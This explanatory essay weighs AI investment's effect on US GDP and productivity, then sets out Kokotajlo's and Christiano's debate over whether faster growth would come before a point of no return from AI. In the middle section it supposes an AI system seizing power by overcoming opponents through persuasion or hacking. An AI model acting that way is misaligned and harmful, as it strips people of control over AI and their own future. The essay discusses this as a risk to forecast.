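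The largest technology companies now plan to spend $500 billion more a year than in 2026, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). This increase is about 1.6% of US GDP. If it all came in one year and the same proportion counted towards GDP as in Oxford Economics' estimate, it would add about one percentage point to growth.

But investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If the companies kept spending the extra $500 billion every year, GDP would stay higher, but the spending would no longer add to growth. If they cut the extra spending, growth would fall by about a percentage point. The macroeconomists in the survey that Econbrowser describes expect the economy to keep growing, and they consider a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next recession.

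The effect of using AI on productivity should still be small, even on optimistic assumptions. In Anthropic's inputs for mid-2026, people use AI for 1.4% of their work, with a log gain of at most 0.45 on each task. Multiplying these figures by labour's 60% share of income gives a total productivity gain of less than 0.4%, built up over several years. Productivity often changes by more than that from one quarter to the next.

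Current data can't show which of Anthropic's three scenarios is closest to the truth, because they all start from the same position in mid-2026 and differ little until after 2027. Productivity data from 2028 and 2029 will be far more informative, especially from industries that use a lot of AI but don't build it.

GDP also misses much of what people already gain from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated that the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month, though a few heavy users raise this average. If someone who values AI at $450 a month pays $20 for it, GDP includes the $20 but not the other $430.

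### Could GDP be the last thing to change?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that GDP is a poor measure of how close the world is to a decisive change caused by AI. He is mainly concerned with a point of no return, after which people could do little to reduce the danger from AI. That point could come years before growth speeds up.

Faster growth and a loss of control would both result from more capable AI, but they might require different abilities and take different amounts of time. For AI to raise GDP, companies have to turn it into products, customers have to buy them, and firms have to reorganise their work. Output may dip during the reorganisation. An AI system trying to seize power would only have to overcome its opponents, perhaps with skills such as persuasion or hacking that had hardly affected the economy.

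Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European states ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse this. World output was still growing slowly at that point, and growth sped up noticeably only in the nineteenth century.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagrees and expects growth to speed up first. Companies could bring AI products to market much faster than they did earlier inventions, so each generation of AI might affect the economy before a much more powerful one arrived. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen and argues only that the order is uncertain, so slow growth is little reassurance.

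Slow growth isn't necessarily a sign of danger. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of a decisive change by 2030, and thinks the probability of normal GDP in 2026 is 90% if the change is coming and 95% if it isn't. If GDP is then normal, they should lower their estimate only from 20% to about 19%.

Measurements inside AI companies could give an earlier warning. Chan and colleagues reported that AI's share of Anthropic's research rose steeply between March and August 2026. US productivity grew at an ordinary pace over the same period.
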